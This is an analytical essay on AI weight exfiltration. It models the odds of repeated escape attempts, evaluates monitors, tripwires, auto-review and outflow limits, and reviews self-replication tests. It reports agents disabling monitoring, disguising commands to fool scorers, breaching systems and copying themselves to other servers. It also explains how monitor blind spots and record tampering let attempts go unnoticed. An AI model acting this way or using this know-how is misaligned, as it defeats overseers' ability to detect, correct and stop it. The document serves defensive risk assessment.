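A model that fails to get its weights out can try again unless somebody notices and stops it. Suppose, for illustration, that an escape takes five steps and the model has an even chance of succeeding at each. A single attempt would succeed about 3% of the time, but a hundred independent attempts that nobody noticed would have about a 96% chance of at least one success.

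Now suppose that a failed attempt may alert somebody who ends the whole campaign. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed one ends the campaign. The model keeps trying until one or the other happens, so even with unlimited attempts its chance of ever succeeding is

P(ever succeeds) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d).

If each failure has a 50% chance of ending the campaign, the model succeeds about 6% of the time. If that chance is 10%, it succeeds about 24% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger model.

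| Chance of success at each step | One attempt | 100 unnoticed attempts | Unlimited attempts, d = 1 in 10 | Unlimited attempts, d = 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 22% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 3% | 96% | 24% | 6% |
| 80% | 33% | nearly 100% | 83% | 49% |

Detecting failed attempts helps most against a model that usually fails. The model in the bottom row has a one-in-three chance of succeeding on its first attempt. In that case, monitors would have to catch it during that attempt, most likely while it was copying the file, which is slow.

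These figures assume that attempts are independent, which they wouldn't be in practice. If the model can't get past some barrier at all, such as a slow cable, more attempts won't help. But a model may keep what it gained from earlier attempts. If it had to repeat only the step that failed, instead of starting over, its chance of success in the middle row would rise from 24% to 62% when one failure in ten ended the campaign, and from 6% to 13% when one in two did. In July, OpenAI's agents kept some of their gains by using material that earlier agents had left behind.

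Monitors can also miss the same thing every time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a monitor catches half of all failures and a 50% chance that it has a blind spot and catches none. On average, it catches a quarter of them. If each failure independently had a 25% chance of ending the campaign, the AI in the five-step model would eventually succeed about 11% of the time. With the possible blind spot, it would succeed about 53% of the time.

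Ending a campaign is also harder than the formula implies. OpenAI shut its agents out of the shared service in early July, but they were back on the internet within two days.

A hundred attempts is plausible. Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026) quotes Axios' report that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, and that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs. Multiplying the two figures would overestimate the number of attempts, because Anthropic had designed those tests so that the model couldn't finish its task without escaping. The tests also involved escaping a sandbox, not copying out weights. Still, over that many runs, a model that very rarely tries something may try it many times.

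### An alert and half an hour to clear it

The best evidence that a company could notice an attempt early comes from OpenAI's study of its own failure. The company's chain-of-thought monitors, which automatically check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, did not run on the July tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff would then have had a warning by about 10 July, but they did not begin to respond until 19 July.

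The estimate is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it was made with hindsight. For its review of old transcripts, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behavior. If the deployed monitors benefited from the same lessons, the result shows that they would catch a repeat of the July incident, though they might do worse against something new.

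OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, any available reasoning, and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra models, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools.

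OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

If OpenAI meets both targets, a pause would come within about an hour of the monitors flagging a problem. That is soon enough if outflow is capped at one megabyte per second, as in the earlier example, because a model could copy out only 3.6 gigabytes in an hour, less than 0.2% of a two-terabyte file. Over an uncapped connection of ten gigabits per second, a common speed in datacenters, it could copy the whole file in about 27 minutes. A company that relies on people to respond to alerts therefore needs an outflow limit as well.

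The rule would have helped on 19 July, when agents read hundreds of stored secrets more than two hours after the first alert. It might not have helped on 27 June, when on-call staff traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. Under the rule, they might still have cleared the alert as a false alarm because hacking was the purpose of the test.

OpenAI plans to rely less on such judgements. According to its technical report, it is building tools that end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases, according to the accompanying blog post. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that only an intruder would touch. A decoy file of weights would work well, because any attempt to copy it would be a strong sign of trouble, even if the model's reasoning looked innocent.

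OpenAI could also make wider use of its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks any action that needs extra permissions before the agent can take it. OpenAI ran the reviewer on a sample of July transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. Such a check can stop an attempt before it does any damage, whereas an alert works only if someone responds in time.

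### Reasons to doubt the monitors

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's tests had found a substantial decline in how much Astra's chain of thought reveals about possible misbehavior. OpenAI was therefore expanding its use of chain-of-thought monitoring just as the monitoring became less informative for its newest model. Detectors that read the model's internal activity may make up for some of the loss, since they don't depend on what the model writes, but OpenAI has given no figures for how often they miss something.

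Agents can also interfere with the monitoring itself. In October, Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* that OpenAI's agents had done this. Once an agent switches off a monitor, every later attempt goes unnoticed, as it would in a monitor's blind spot. The obvious precaution is to run the monitor on machines the agent can't reach and to raise an alarm if it stops reporting.

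OpenAI was also slow to find other incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the company classed two of the newly disclosed cases as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Reuters, as quoted by Slashdot, found that outside researchers had uncovered many of the incidents before OpenAI did. These cases came from the summer, when OpenAI was still extending its new monitoring, so they are weak evidence of how well that monitoring works. They do suggest that OpenAI's earlier record of incidents was far from complete, and that a count of zero weight thefts from the same period deserves some caution.

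### Records that an agent can alter

Investigators usually start working out what an agent did from its transcript, the record of its reasoning, its commands and the results. In the July incident, some transcripts contained disguised commands, where the transcript showed one command but the agent had run another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, or about 7%.

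All the disguised commands METR found were small tests with no further effect. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to fool people. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and the share was around 50% under looser criteria.

The 7% is probably an underestimate. METR used an AI model to search for disguised commands, and the model missed several that the investigators knew about. More extensive disguises would have been harder to find, and METR could not rule out that it had missed some.

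OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see, but METR says that agents altered results in the transcripts it was given. These statements can both be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one METR received. If they read the same record, OpenAI's statement is too strong.

When the agents set up a disguise, they left traces in the transcript, so a careful reader could tell that something had happened, though not always what happened next. By 13 July, when METR's investigation period ended, the agents had apparently not found a way to change what a transcript already contained. They gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems in the following days, and METR couldn't rule out that they found a way then.

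They also left their written reasoning alone, even though anyone reading it would have learned about the tampering. METR isn't sure why. Possibly it's because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so they have had little to gain from disguising it. If a company began punishing models for suspicious reasoning, it might lose this way of catching them, because they could learn to leave the suspicious parts out.

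A developer therefore shouldn't rely on transcripts alone to show that no weights left the datacenter. It needs at least one record that no agent could have changed, such as the reading on a meter attached to the outgoing cable. If the transcripts account for two gigabytes of outgoing data and the meter shows 200, investigators know that the transcripts are incomplete, even if they can't yet tell which ones. The meters Greenblatt proposes would suit this purpose because they have no network connection through which an agent could change the readings.

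### Setting up a copy on someone else's computer

If a complete copy of the weights reaches an outside computer, it does nothing until a person or program runs it. Running it requires suitable hardware, a way to pay for that hardware or steal its use, and enough concealment to keep it running.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published the most direct test of whether a model can copy itself to another machine, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told agents to break into a particular server and set up a working language model on it, along with the program needed to run it as an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

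| Model | Weights it copied | Successful runs, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

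The best result, 81%, is for Claude Opus 4.6 copying the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, a much smaller open-weight model, rather than its own. The researchers gave it Qwen's weights because its own were in Anthropic's datacenter, out of its reach. The result shows that Opus 4.6 could install a model on a hacked server, but not whether it could have obtained its own weights. With only 36 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

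The researchers deliberately made the targets weak. Each server ran a simple application with one easy flaw and none of a real company's defenses. The researchers told the agents which server to attack, and nobody was trying to catch them. Claude Opus 4.5 broke in on all 37 of its runs but produced a working copy on only six, so much of the later improvement came from getting better at installing the copy, and little came from better hacking.

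The open-weight models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a computer in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a server in the United States, and the new copies went on to servers in Finland and India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. This shows that such a chain is possible, but a typical attempt would probably fail sooner. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If success at each stage were independent, a single try at each would complete all three about once in a thousand times.

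### A small model and a very large one

Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two H100s, a common type of AI processor, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needs only one older processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

A frontier model needs much more hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of them just to hold its weights. At the same rental prices, they would cost roughly $33 to $52 an hour, or about $280,000 to $460,000 a year if the copy ran continuously. A two-terabyte model would cost about twice as much. The processors would also need fast connections to one another, which rules out collecting spare machines from around the internet. Newer processors have more memory, and compression could shrink the file, so these figures should fall.

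A model skilled enough to escape might be able to earn or steal that much money. But it would need a large group of expensive, well-connected processors, which narrows the search for anyone trying to find it. Even for the small models, Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable processors and that the models can break into, though they did not test this.

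Neither Palisade's tests nor Anthropic's later simplified trials measured whether a model could keep a frontier-sized copy running against opposition for a week.

### Finding every copy

A spreading model would leave signs, including large file transfers and unusual activity on expensive processors. Air and colleagues think this makes detection possible in principle but hard in practice. Companies that work with AI move large models around every day. The agents also set up their copies differently between runs, so finding one copy wouldn't tell an investigator exactly what to look for elsewhere. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder, while each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make.

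That comparison somewhat understates the defenders' chances. Whoever pays for a server with a dozen high-end processors usually wants to use it, so they would probably notice a large model running there sooner than they would notice an intruder quietly reading email. A small model on a neglected machine could go unnoticed for much longer.

The more copies exist when the search begins, the harder it is to find them all. If investigators had a 95% chance of finding any given copy, they would have about a 60% chance of finding all of ten copies and only about an 8% chance of finding all of fifty. A dormant backup on an ordinary hard drive would be harder to find than a running copy, because it uses no processors and sends no traffic. This is the main reason to agree with Leike that an escape is probably impossible to reverse completely.

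Defenders might not have to reverse it completely, though. If each copy makes fewer than one new copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down, the number of copies shrinks to zero. At the 6% success rate on the third server, a copy would need about 17 attempts to produce one more. Against properly defended servers it would need far more, and each attempt might give it away. But if models improve faster than ordinary companies repair their systems, each copy could start to make more than one new copy on average, and the number would grow.

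Ladish, who directs Palisade and co-wrote its study, warns in Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that the world is rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". Outside experts were less alarmed. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites other research for the view that being able to copy itself doesn't alone make a system dangerous, and that its autonomy, persistence, goals and access matter much more. For now, Ladish's warning fits small open-weight models better than frontier ones. But people can already download the small models, so an escape would add little to the danger they pose.

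### Falling behind

Leike expected an escaped model to lose influence as newer models overtook it, and the pace of progress in 2026 supports him. By September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which got through the hardened network that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A copy of Sol that escaped in July would by then have faced defenders with a much stronger model.

Open-weight models are also catching up. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B did better than the best models Anthropic and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025. Once anyone can download a model as capable as the escaped one, a criminal who finds the escaped copy gains little from it.

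But a model that falls behind newer ones keeps the abilities it had. An escaped copy could still attack a hospital whose software was a year out of date. Air and colleagues also note that a capable system could substitute another model, so an escaped agent could install a newer open-weight model and pass on its goals as instructions. Falling behind would then limit the harm from the escaped weights, but might not end the operation they had started.

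The first weeks after an escape would be the most dangerous, because the copy would still be close to the best AI available and defenders would know least about it. A developer that took months to notice, as OpenAI did with some of its incidents, would miss those weeks, when a search would matter most.

### Pulling the plug

*Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that switching off a dangerous model would fail in practice because people would act too late. Models run in corporate datacenters, and companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue. When tests showed models planning to steal their own weights, companies found reasons to dismiss the results, such as that the test was contrived. A model smarter than people would also hide its intentions until it had somewhere else to run,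 perhaps in the datacenter of a hostile state or as smaller copies on stolen computers.

The claim about hiding is hard to test because it concerns models more capable than any that exist. If such a model could hide every sign of its intentions, none of the monitoring described above would help. Current models are a long way from that. OpenAI's agents wrote down their plans in detail, and the ones that took over a research cluster on 19 July set off an alarm before they did so.

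The part about revenue looks weaker than it did before the summer. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model behind the July attack. It also paused reinforcement training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It paused training again in late September and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI says the earlier changes greatly hampered its research.

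All of these measures affected models that had no paying customers yet. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, stayed on sale. No company has yet had to decide whether to withdraw a major product because it suspected that copies of it were misbehaving. If a copy had already escaped, switching off the product would not stop that copy. The developer would have to persuade other companies, possibly in other countries, to turn off machines that they were renting out or using themselves. OpenAI did not find the last running version of its research model until 29 July, even though the model was on the company's own computers, where it could search freely and nobody had a reason to refuse.
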